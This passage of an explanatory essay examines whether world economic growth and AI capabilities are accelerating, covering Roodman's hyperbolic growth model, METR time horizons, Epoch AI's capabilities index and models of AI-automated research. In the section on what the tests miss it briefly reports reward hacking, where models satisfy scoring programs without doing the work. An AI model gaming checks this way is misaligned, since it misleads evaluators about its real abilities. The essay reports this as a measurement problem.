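Most fitted curves treat history as a smooth path with errors scattered around it. But a plague or a lost war changes everything that comes after it. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, built such shocks into the growth process itself. His series starts in 10,000 BC with four million people living on $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in total, and ends with $73.6 trillion in 2019. In simplified form, the model is

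growth rate = *sY*^*B* + *δ* + random shock

where *Y* is world output, *s* reflects how much people reinvest and how well it works, and *δ* is mostly depreciation. If *B* were zero, growth would be exponential on average. Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which means that doubling the economy raises the first term by nearly half.

Roodman then simulated thousands of alternative histories. In one of them the economy takes off before 3000 BC, and in others it still hasn't taken off by AD 5000. Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. He had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible but avoidable. Instead, starting from 2019, the calculated chance of avoiding it was about 1 in 10⁶⁹. The median date for reaching infinite output was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

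He also checked each observation against a model fitted only to earlier data. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the model's predictions, so the Industrial Revolution was a bigger break than the model allows for. The four observations since 1990 were all at low percentiles. When he fitted the model to the whole series, each observation after 1960 was at a lower percentile than the one before.

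A smooth hyperbola with Roodman's exponent and an end date of 2047 gives a rough idea of the shortfall. On that curve, output would have grown by a factor of 2.6 between 2000 and 2019, and its growth rate would have reached 6.5% a year by 2019. Actual output doubled, growing by an average of 3.7% a year. From 2019 to 2026 the curve rises by another 68%, while growth of 3.7% a year would add 29%.

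The curve's end date is a poor guide to when anything will happen, because it moves later when growth falls short and the curve is refitted. With data up to 2000, Roodman's median date is 2031. Adding nineteen more years of data moves it to 2047. Using De Long's output estimates up to 2000 instead gives 2022, which has passed. Johansen and Sornette (2000), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, fitted both population and economic data and arrived at 2052, give or take ten years.

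The choice of data series matters even more. With population alone, the same model's median simulation becomes infinite in 2175. Roodman also tried output per person in France, using France as a stand-in for the most advanced economy of each period. This should track technology more closely than total output does, but the median simulation becomes infinite by 6600 BC.

Roodman takes the model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that it leaves out something that starts to matter as growth speeds up. In one simulation, he let production use up natural resources, and output shot upward and then collapsed to zero. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that output could surge or collapse.

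### How much the early figures can support

All these models depend on numbers that nobody recorded at the time. Kremer and Roodman both use population estimates by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argues that the early figures are too close to guesswork to show a steady acceleration.

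Changing one uncertain population estimate can turn an apparent slowdown in growth into an acceleration. Kremer's table gives 50 million people in 1000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 265 million in AD 1000, so annual growth slowed from 0.12% between the first two dates to 0.04% between the last two. If the true figure for AD 1 was 85 million, annual growth instead rose from 0.05% to 0.11%. A database that Roodman uses to weight his observations gives an uncertainty of 75% either way for AD 1, so 85 million is well within the range.

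Output figures are even less reliable. For most dates before 1500, Roodman assumed that income per person rose in step with population, because there is almost no direct evidence of income. De Long estimated early incomes from a relationship between income and population growth that he observed mainly in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The long output series is therefore mostly the population series with an assumption about income added.

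Researchers have a handful of population estimates for the hunting era. Hanson (2000) rejected the older ones because they were given without sources and had never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. One of his replacements was half a million people between one million and 500,000 BC. Roodman checked its source and found that the population density and land area there multiply to 9.65 million. Hanson's doubling time of 224,000 years depends partly on the half-million figure.

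Kremer has a fair reply to some of this. Random errors in the population estimates make the link between population and growth harder to detect, because an underestimate in one period makes population look too low and the growth that follows look too fast. The overall rise in growth is also too large for any plausible error to hide. Population grew by less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC, about 0.04% from then to AD 1, 0.07% from AD 1 to 1600, and 2% in the 1960s.

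Roodman tested his model by raising or lowering the early figures, the oldest by as much as a factor of 2.7, and the median date moved by only three or four years. But he shifted all the figures in the same direction, so he tested for errors in their general level and not for errors like the one in the AD 1 example, which changes the order of fast and slow periods. A commenter under Garfinkel's essay, apparently Roodman, concedes that with data this bad, elaborate mathematics may add little to verbal argument.

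The evidence supports a large rise in growth rates over ten thousand years, but it isn't enough to determine whether the rise was continuous or came in two or three jumps. Data from separate histories would help more than additional data points from the same history. Roodman looked into fitting a model to each region separately, but found that Eurasia dominates the world total and that the early records for Africa and the Americas are too sparse to fit.

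The best measurements of world output come from recent decades, which fit the pattern of accelerating growth worst. *Hyperbolic growth*, a post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, lists how long each doubling of output has taken since the time of Christ. The first took 1,000 years, and the next seven took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The 15-year doubling ended in 1975. The next took 20 years, and the one in progress when he wrote had already taken longer. Anyone who uses the earlier acceleration as a forecast has to explain why it stopped.

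### Would AI workers restart the loop?

The usual explanation is that one link in Kremer's feedback loop broke. Tom Davidson's report *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, published by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), describes the loop as ideas leading to more output, output to more people, and people to more ideas. It dates the break to around 1880, when families in the leading economies began to respond to higher incomes by having fewer children. Since about 1900, output per person in those economies has grown by roughly 2% a year, with no sign of speeding up.

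The theory can account for that steadiness only if ideas also get harder to find. World population has grown about fivefold since 1900, so in Kremer's simplest version technology should now advance five times as fast as it did then. If each advance makes the next one harder, the growth rate of technology eventually becomes proportional to that of population. Kremer found values for the difficulty of research that reproduce both the old acceleration and the modern steadiness. One theory can therefore fit both eras, but he chose two numbers to match two facts, so the fit does not test the theory.

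AI could restore the link between output and the number of workers, because output can pay for more AI workers directly. In Kremer's equations, *p* would become the number of AI workers, and the cost of running one would replace subsistence income *ȳ*. If their owners keep adding workers as long as each produces more than it costs, the number of workers again equals (*A*/*ȳ*)^(1/(1 − *α*)), and the growth rate again rises with that number. Rich families having fewer children would no longer limit the research workforce. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* considers slower growth likely while the workforce depends on births, but allows that machine labour could remove that limit.

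Unlike the fitted curves, the argument explains the slowdown and gives a condition for ending it. But it loses most of the support that the curves seemed to provide. If growth depends on closing the loop, the year 2047 has no special meaning, and the timing depends entirely on when suitable AI arrives.

The historical data also cannot show whether AI workers can replace people throughout research and production. In every period covered, the additional inventors were people who could do the whole job, from noticing a problem to testing a solution in a field or workshop. If AI does nine tenths of the work and people must do the rest, the number of people can still limit the pace of technological change.

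In the Malthusian economy, higher output led to a larger population without anyone planning it, because better-fed families had more surviving children. Building AI workers, by contrast, is an investment that owners will keep making only while they expect a return. AI workers also need chips and electricity, whose supply has to grow along with the workforce. In Kremer's model, land is the only fixed input, and it accounts for a modest share of output. No historical series shows how much energy or materials would limit an economy that could add workers at will.

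There is some historical evidence on whether research gets harder too quickly for extra workers to make up for it. Roodman's theoretical model assumes that output can be reinvested in every input except natural resources. In this model, a no-growth economy is unstable if a measure of how each advance affects later research is above −9. Using data adapted from Bloom and colleagues, he estimates this measure at about −3 for the United States. That is well above the threshold, but the threshold depends on illustrative values for the other inputs, and the estimate is based on human researchers between 1930 and 2015.

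## Benchmark scores and computing power: is AI progress speeding up?

Kremer's loop would restart only with AI systems that can do a researcher's whole job. AI models are clearly getting better at parts of that job, but it is harder to tell whether their progress is speeding up. On the scales researchers usually use, scores on the main indexes began to climb faster in 2024 and have climbed at a fairly steady pace since. On other reasonable scales, the same models' progress appears to be speeding up or slowing down.

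### Compute, money and efficiency

Developers improve models partly by using more training compute. Sevilla and Roldán (2024) estimated in *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* that the compute used in the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to early 2024. Much of this growth came from higher spending. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that the cost of the most expensive runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. The rest of the growth in compute came from newer chips and better use of them.

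Developers also learn to get more from the same compute, but estimates of how quickly vary widely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. It estimated that the compute required for a given result halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of five to 14 months. That range means a fixed amount of compute became 1.8 to 5.3 times as effective each year.

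Growth in compute and growth in efficiency multiply. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency 2.8-fold (the eight-month estimate), "effective compute" grows about 12.6-fold. Across the full range of efficiency estimates, it grows between 8-fold and 24-fold. If growth in physical compute fell to 1.5-fold a year and efficiency growth held steady at 2.8-fold, effective compute would grow only 4.2-fold. Test scores tend to rise with the logarithm of effective compute, so progress would slow by a little over two fifths.

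That calculation treats efficiency as independent of compute, which may be wrong. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested individual innovations in small experiments and could explain less than a tenfold gain in efficiency. Ho and colleagues' work implies a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023. Most of the gap closed once Gundlach and colleagues accounted for the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, because its advantage over older designs grows with scale. Some of the growth in efficiency would therefore stop if compute stopped growing.

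Physical compute can't keep growing this fast for long. If costs kept growing 2.4-fold a year, by the 2040s a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about as much as the world economy produces in a year, and investors would stop paying well before that. Electricity is a nearer limit. If demand at a training site doubled every year, a site that draws one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, would draw 32 gigawatts after five years, about as much as the United Kingdom uses on average. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. Three companies make nearly all of it, and a new factory takes them years to build.

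### How METR measures a time horizon

To track what models can do over several years, researchers need a measure that outlasts any single benchmark. Once models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, researchers call it saturated and write a harder one. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that scores on the new test aren't comparable with scores on the old one.

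METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, gets around this by using human working time as a common scale. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. The professionals know little about each project beforehand, so a "two-hour task" is one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours, and often less for someone who already knew the project.

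An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. In simplified form,

*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Take a model with a horizon of one hour and a *β* of 1. It succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Its 99% horizon would be 36 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks.

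A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks at its 50% horizon. METR found that GPT-5, an OpenAI model whose horizon it then put at a little over two hours, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI system can run unattended. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

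### How Epoch AI combines benchmarks

The research institute Epoch AI combines scores from more than three dozen benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using at least four scores for each model. The statistical method is similar to those used to compare pupils who sat different exam papers. It assumes that each model has an unknown ability, and that each benchmark has an unknown difficulty and steepness, which is how sharply scores rise with ability. A computer estimates all of these together by finding the values that best fit the actual scores.

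The index can compare models that took different sets of tests, as long as the sets overlap. Suppose an older model scored 90% on an easy test and 20% on a hard one, while a newer model scored 60% on the hard test and never took the easy one. Because both models took the hard test, the index can estimate how the newer one would have done on the easy test. A long chain of such overlaps connects models released years apart.

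Epoch AI fixes the index's scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them. A single score doesn't show how models differ in what they do well. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's Claude models score higher on software engineering, and lower on mathematics, than expected from their overall index values.

The table below gives values for selected models. Most of the time horizons come from a revised set that METR (2026) published in January, with confidence intervals in brackets. The figures for o1 and Claude Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

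| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9) | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | | 130 (fixed) |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 min | 142.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 min (32–106) | |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 min (74–201) | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 min (117–480) | 150 (fixed) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | | 154.0 |
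| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 min (170–729) | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours (5–66) | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | |

METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, so the January figures are slightly out of date. In April, Lee gave a figure of about three hours for GPT-5.

The last time horizon in the table comes from a new set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, reports METR's first results with it. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes the additions as far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, puts GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about a working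 week and the current doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. The week is a rounded, second-hand figure, and time horizons from different task sets aren't exactly comparable.

METR's doubling time was about seven months for models released between 2019 and 2025. In the January set, it was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. These figures suggest acceleration, but the November figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, does not indicate that the doubling time has kept shrinking.

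### Testing eight curves on unseen data

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tests directly for acceleration in four measures. Two are the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon. The third is a mathematics index that combines school-competition and research-level problems, and the fourth comes from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models get five attempts to submit working code without external tools. Epoch AI's analysts fitted eight curves to each measure.

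| Curve | Formula for score *y* at time *t* | What happens to the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | *a* + *bt* | It stays constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | It can jump once and then stay constant |
| Broken line | One line, or two that meet at a breakpoint | It changes once at most |
| Log-augmented | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | It rises, ever more slowly |
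| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | It rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 | It rises, at a rate that depends on *p* |
| Exponential | *a* + *be*^(*ct*) | It rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | It becomes infinite at a finite date |

The analysts judged each curve by its predictions to avoid favouring those with the most parameters. For the ECI, they fitted every curve to the scores of models released up to June 2024 and measured how far each one missed the later scores. They then added the next model and refitted the curves, repeating this until they ran out of data. They had decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months.

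They also prepared the data in four ways. One version kept only models that beat every earlier score, another used the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and two converted the record scores into daily values. When companies release models more often, the extra data points can look like faster progress, and the daily versions guard against this. The main conclusions were the same each time.

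On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, the study found strong evidence that progress had sped up compared with a single line fitted to data from 2023 onward. Across the three, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem in writing before answering, and OpenAI released the first in September 2024. Reasoning models started from a higher level than other models, and their scores rose two to three times as fast. On WeirdML V2, the study found no acceleration, and a single line gave the best predictions.

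The choice among the accelerating curves is much less certain. The analysts tested the ranking by leaving out single observations or short blocks of data and checking whether another curve then ranked first. For each measure, several of the curves that bend upward did about as well as the reasoning split. The split also has an advantage that no test on past data can remove, because its designers knew in 2026 that reasoning models had arrived and done well, which nobody fitting a curve in June 2024 could have known.

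WeirdML shows no speedup, possibly because its tight limits on attempts and tools are unlike the conditions for which companies have recently been training their models. But the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change of pace could have gone undetected. The three measures that did accelerate consist largely of programming and mathematics and cover many of the same models, so they are weaker evidence than three independent measures would be.

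### One jump, or a rising curve?

Later ECI scores are consistent with a single change of pace. Epoch AI calculates that the highest score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, while models without reasoning have gained six points a year. At 14 points a year, the top score should be in the mid-160s by autumn 2026. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the pace at about eight points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterward, but warned that scores for models from before 2023 are very uncertain.

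The dates don't quite match the explanation that reasoning models caused the speedup. Epoch AI places the ECI's change of pace in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, and finds a smaller speedup of 40% in METR's series in October 2024. Breakpoints in short series are imprecise, so a gap of a few months may mean little. Reasoning models also arrived with heavier reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for correct answers, and with more computing power for each answer. The scores can't show how much each of these changes contributed.

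OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian-language news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The difference between 14 and 16.4 is too small to establish a second acceleration, especially since the figures come from different versions of the index and cover different periods. Anthropic's own version, the AECI, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* However, the AECI tracks one company's models, not the best available at each date.

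Nagy and colleagues couldn't tell whether computing had sped up once or kept accelerating. In AI, a second period of steady progress has so far followed the first. If progress were following a hyperbola, ECI scores would by now be visibly above a straight line, unless the date at which the curve reaches infinity were still far off.

The faster pace could also be temporary. If a company raises the share of its training compute that goes to reinforcement learning from 1% to 50% over two years, its compute for reinforcement learning grows sevenfold a year even with no increase in total compute. After that, the share can at most double. If reinforcement learning caused most of the speedup in 2024, progress may slow when its share of compute stops rising, well before electricity runs short.

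### The same progress on three scales

The ECI has no natural unit, so it is an assumption that a straight line on it means steady progress, as it has been treated so far. A statistician could replace each model's ability score with its exponential and change the formula to match. The new scale would predict exactly the same test results, but the straight line would become a curve that gets steeper.

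Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb for converting between the two main measures. Among the models METR has tested, a gain of about five ECI points has corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon. A gain of 14 points a year is therefore 2.8 doublings, or a sevenfold increase. The next table follows an imaginary model that starts with a 50% horizon of one hour and improves at this rate. The last column applies the logistic formula above with a *β* of 1.

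| Year | Index | 50% time horizon | Success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 hour | 50% |
| 1 | 114 | 7 hours | 87.5% |
| 2 | 128 | 49 hours | 98% |
| 3 | 142 | 343 hours | 99.7% |

All three columns describe the same model, but they show different patterns of progress. Progress is constant on the index. Measured in hours, it accelerates, with gains of 6, 42 and 294. On the one-hour tasks, it nearly stops after the second year because there is almost nothing left to gain.

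METR's scale has a unit, the minute, but that alone doesn't show whether progress is speeding up either. METR plots time horizons on a logarithmic scale, which treats each doubling as an equal step. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. It estimated from the data how difficulty for AI rises with human working time and found that it barely rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

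This changes how to interpret the table of real models. Horizons rose from 3.5 minutes to 40 in the 21 months between GPT-4 and o1, mostly over a range where longer tasks are only slightly harder. They then rose from 40 minutes to 320 in the 11 months to Claude Opus 4.5, over a range where difficulty increases faster with length. Measured by difficulty, the speedup after 2024 was probably larger than the doubling times suggest. However, the range where difficulty barely rises could be peculiar to METR's tasks, and difficulty is a statistical estimate whose unit depends on the statistical model used.

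The evidence that the pace changed in 2024 is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular shape of the curve. Progress on the ECI went from eight points a year to 15, and smoothly rescaling the index would leave a kink at the same date. Whether progress was steady or speeding up on either side of that break depends on the scale. A good reason for choosing one scale over another would have to come from a quantity that matters outside the tests, such as how much research people complete in a month with a model's help.

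### What the tests miss

The newest models are the hardest to measure, because few tasks are difficult enough for them. METR's January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of those and relied on estimates for the rest. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, covers almost four doublings, or more than a year of progress at recent rates. Lee quotes David Rein of METR calling the measurement "extremely noisy". When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

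The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR revised its tasks in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. The uncertainty ranges for the two doubling times overlap, and the revision suggests that a difference of a month or so could come from the tasks alone.

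Cheating adds to the uncertainty. Models sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find such runs, and human reviewers then decide how to score them. Because there are only 31 long tasks, a few of these decisions can matter. A model that tricks the scoring program on three of those tasks raises its apparent success rate on long tasks by about ten percentage points.

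In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people on unrealistic tasks. He considers the tasks unrealistic because a program can score them, they involve no other agents, resources are rarely scarce and mistakes seldom carry a penalty. He concludes that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

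His point about the human times casts more doubt on the individual horizons than on the trend. If the people METR hired all took twice as long as typical experts, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. The trend would change only if the error varied with task length, which could easily happen among the longest tasks, where most of the times are estimates.

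The point about scoring is harder to answer. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks where a computer can check the result, and benchmark designers prefer such tasks for the same reason. Benchmarks may therefore overrepresent the tasks on which models are improving fastest. METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their output as a whole than when a program checked it. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

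Tests on real work give similar results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores. Naam argues that the tasks AI can handle inside OpenAI and Google are also far shorter than benchmark trends imply.

Poor results on such work show how good the models are now, not how fast they are improving. A model could fall well short of an employee this year and still have improved more in the past twelve months than in the previous three years. Researchers have tested judgment in only a few generations of models, too few to repeat Epoch AI's comparison of curves. The acceleration of 2024 is well established for programming and mathematics, but nobody yet has the data to say whether it extended to the parts of research that a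 computer can't grade.

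## Models of AI research done by AI

If AI systems learned to do every part of AI research, including the parts that a computer can't grade, progress would jump at first because companies could put far more researchers to work. Progress after that is harder to predict. Better AI researchers would find improvements faster, but each improvement would probably be harder to find than the last, as Bloom and colleagues found for computer chips. Economists have a standard equation for weighing these two effects, but the result depends mainly on one ratio that nobody has measured well.

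### The equation and its threshold

The standard model is

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*)

*A* is software efficiency, or how much AI work a fixed stock of chips can do. *R* is research effort, for example the number of researchers. The constant *c* sets the overall speed.

The exponent *λ* (lambda) describes how well researchers work in parallel. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. But researchers duplicate some of each other's work, so *λ* is probably lower. At 0.7, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 62%. The exponent *β* (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve.

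While people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, *R* rises in proportion to *A*, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The equation then becomes

growth rate of *A* = constant × *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

With each improvement, the growth rate rises if the ratio *r* = *λ*/*β* is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. Tom Davidson, quoted in *The AI explosion might never happen*, defines *r* as the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

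Suppose that *λ* = 1 and the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes one month. If *r* is 1.25, then *β* is 0.8, and each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before. The doubling times add up to 1/(1 − 2^(−0.2)), or about 7.7 months, at which point efficiency becomes infinite. If *r* is 0.8, then *β* is 1.25, and each doubling takes about 19% longer than the one before.

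| Gain in efficiency | Months at *r* = 0.8 | Months at *r* = 1 | Months at *r* = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32-fold | 7.3 | 5 | 3.9 |
| 1,000-fold | 25 | 10 | 5.8 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 164 | 20 | 7.2 |
| Infinite | never | never | 7.7 |

No real process reaches the last row. A fixed stock of chips can do only a limited number of calculations per second, and every task has a best possible program for those chips. As researchers get close to that program, further gains become scarce, *r* drops below 1 and the curve flattens. Training data could run short well before then. The equation may still describe the early doublings reasonably well.

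In the early rows of the table, the value of *r* matters much less than the length of the first doubling. A 32-fold gain takes four months in one case and seven in another, and both would be extraordinarily fast. AI could therefore produce a large burst of progress even if the loop can't sustain itself. Suppose that efficiency triples every year before automation, that AI researchers then make progress ten times as fast, and that *r* is only 0.7. With the number of chips fixed, the first year brings 3.7 years' worth of progress at the old pace, the second brings 1.3 and the third 0.8. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* cites a technical note on the Alignment Forum whose model also used an *r* of 0.7 and gave 3.5 years of progress in the first year.

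### Estimating r from the past

Nobody can yet observe fully automated AI research, so researchers estimate *r* from the period when people did the work. If efficiency grows at a steady rate while research effort rises, the extra effort must be just cancelling out the growing difficulty. In the equation, *λ* times the growth rate of *R* then equals *β* times the growth rate of *A*. Rearranging gives

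*r* = growth rate of *A* / growth rate of *R*

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, used this approach, comparing software progress with growth in the number of researchers. It concluded that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. In related work, Davidson and colleagues at Forethought judged that a software feedback loop would more likely than not speed up after full automation.

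Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated the returns to research in several kinds of software in 2024. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues write in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that these estimates and Forethought's work both indicate that progress would slow if research effort stayed fixed. That means *β* is above zero, which hardly anyone disputes, but there is disagreement about whether *β* is larger than *λ*.

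Cunningham and colleagues also collected published growth rates for both parts of the ratio. Estimates of efficiency growth range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, and staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year. The next table gives the resulting ratios, using logarithms to convert the yearly multiples into growth rates.

| Efficiency growth per year | What the estimate covers | *r* if effort doubles yearly | *r* if effort triples yearly |
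|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training, small models | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Initial training, largest models | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Initial training | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 3.3 | 2.1 |

The published numbers are compatible with both a loop that dies out quickly and one that runs away. Most of the uncertainty is about software progress, because companies stopped publishing the training compute of their models and outsiders can no longer tell how much of a model's improvement comes from better software rather than more chips. Cunningham and colleagues use the middle row with effort tripling, so their *r* is exactly 1. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated their own economic model and, according to Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, concluded that ideas in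 AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule out an *r* above 1.

Estimates based only on the number of researchers also overstate how much the researchers contributed, because the number of chips available for experiments grew at the same time, and some of the progress surely came from the chips. AI would multiply the researchers but not the chips, so these estimates would overstate its effect on progress too.

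### Can more thinking replace more experiments?

People who research AI learn a great deal by training models and seeing what happens. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used about 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs and the other 90% for experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. If a company gained a million AI systems that could do research but no more chips, most of them might have to wait for compute to run their experiments.

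How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ* (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. Let *L* be research labour and *E* the compute for experiments, and set both to 1 at the start. If the two contribute equally at first, research effort is

*R* = (½*L*^*ρ* + ½*E*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

At *σ* = 1 the formula becomes √(*LE*). The table shows how research effort changes when AI multiplies labour while compute stays the same.

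| Labour multiplied by | Effort at *σ* = 0.5 | Effort at *σ* = 1 | Effort at *σ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 100 | 2,550 |

When labour is a poor substitute for experiments, even an unlimited number of researchers can only double research effort, and no value of *r* can produce an explosion. When labour is a good substitute, limited compute hardly slows the researchers.

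The threshold is different in the middle column. If labour's share of research effort is *s*, effort rises with *A*^*s* instead of *A*, and growth speeds up only if *s* × *r* is above 1. With a share of one half, *r* has to be above 2. One estimate puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. At that share, *r* has to be above 3, which only one cell of the earlier table reaches.

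Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate *σ* from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They used changes in the price of compute relative to researchers' pay. Compute and researchers are good substitutes if companies spend a larger share of their budgets on compute when it gets cheaper, and poor substitutes if that share falls. Whitfill and Wu fitted two versions of the model. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

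One difficulty is deciding what counts as an experiment. The world's stock of AI chips has recently grown 3.3-fold a year. A company whose compute grows at that rate can run more than three times as many experiments each year if ideas tested on small models also work on large ones. If an experiment has to be as big as the latest training runs, which have grown about 4.5-fold a year, the company can run about a quarter fewer each year. If full-size experiments are necessary, researchers must already have found ways around the shortage, because AI progress has continued while such experiments have become scarcer.

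Labour can probably substitute for some compute, because researchers with more time to think could choose experiments more carefully, stop failing ones earlier and catch mistakes before using any chips. But even a precise estimate of *σ* from past data might not hold under automation. Labour and compute both grew by large factors in the period the data cover, whereas automation might multiply labour a thousandfold with compute almost unchanged.

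Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue for testing the question directly. A company could give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress, although this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a less expensive version that uses AI labour in place of human labour. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would be opinions, but if managers thought that doubling the researchers alone would achieve almost nothing, an intelligence explosion would look much less likely.

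### When AI does part of the work

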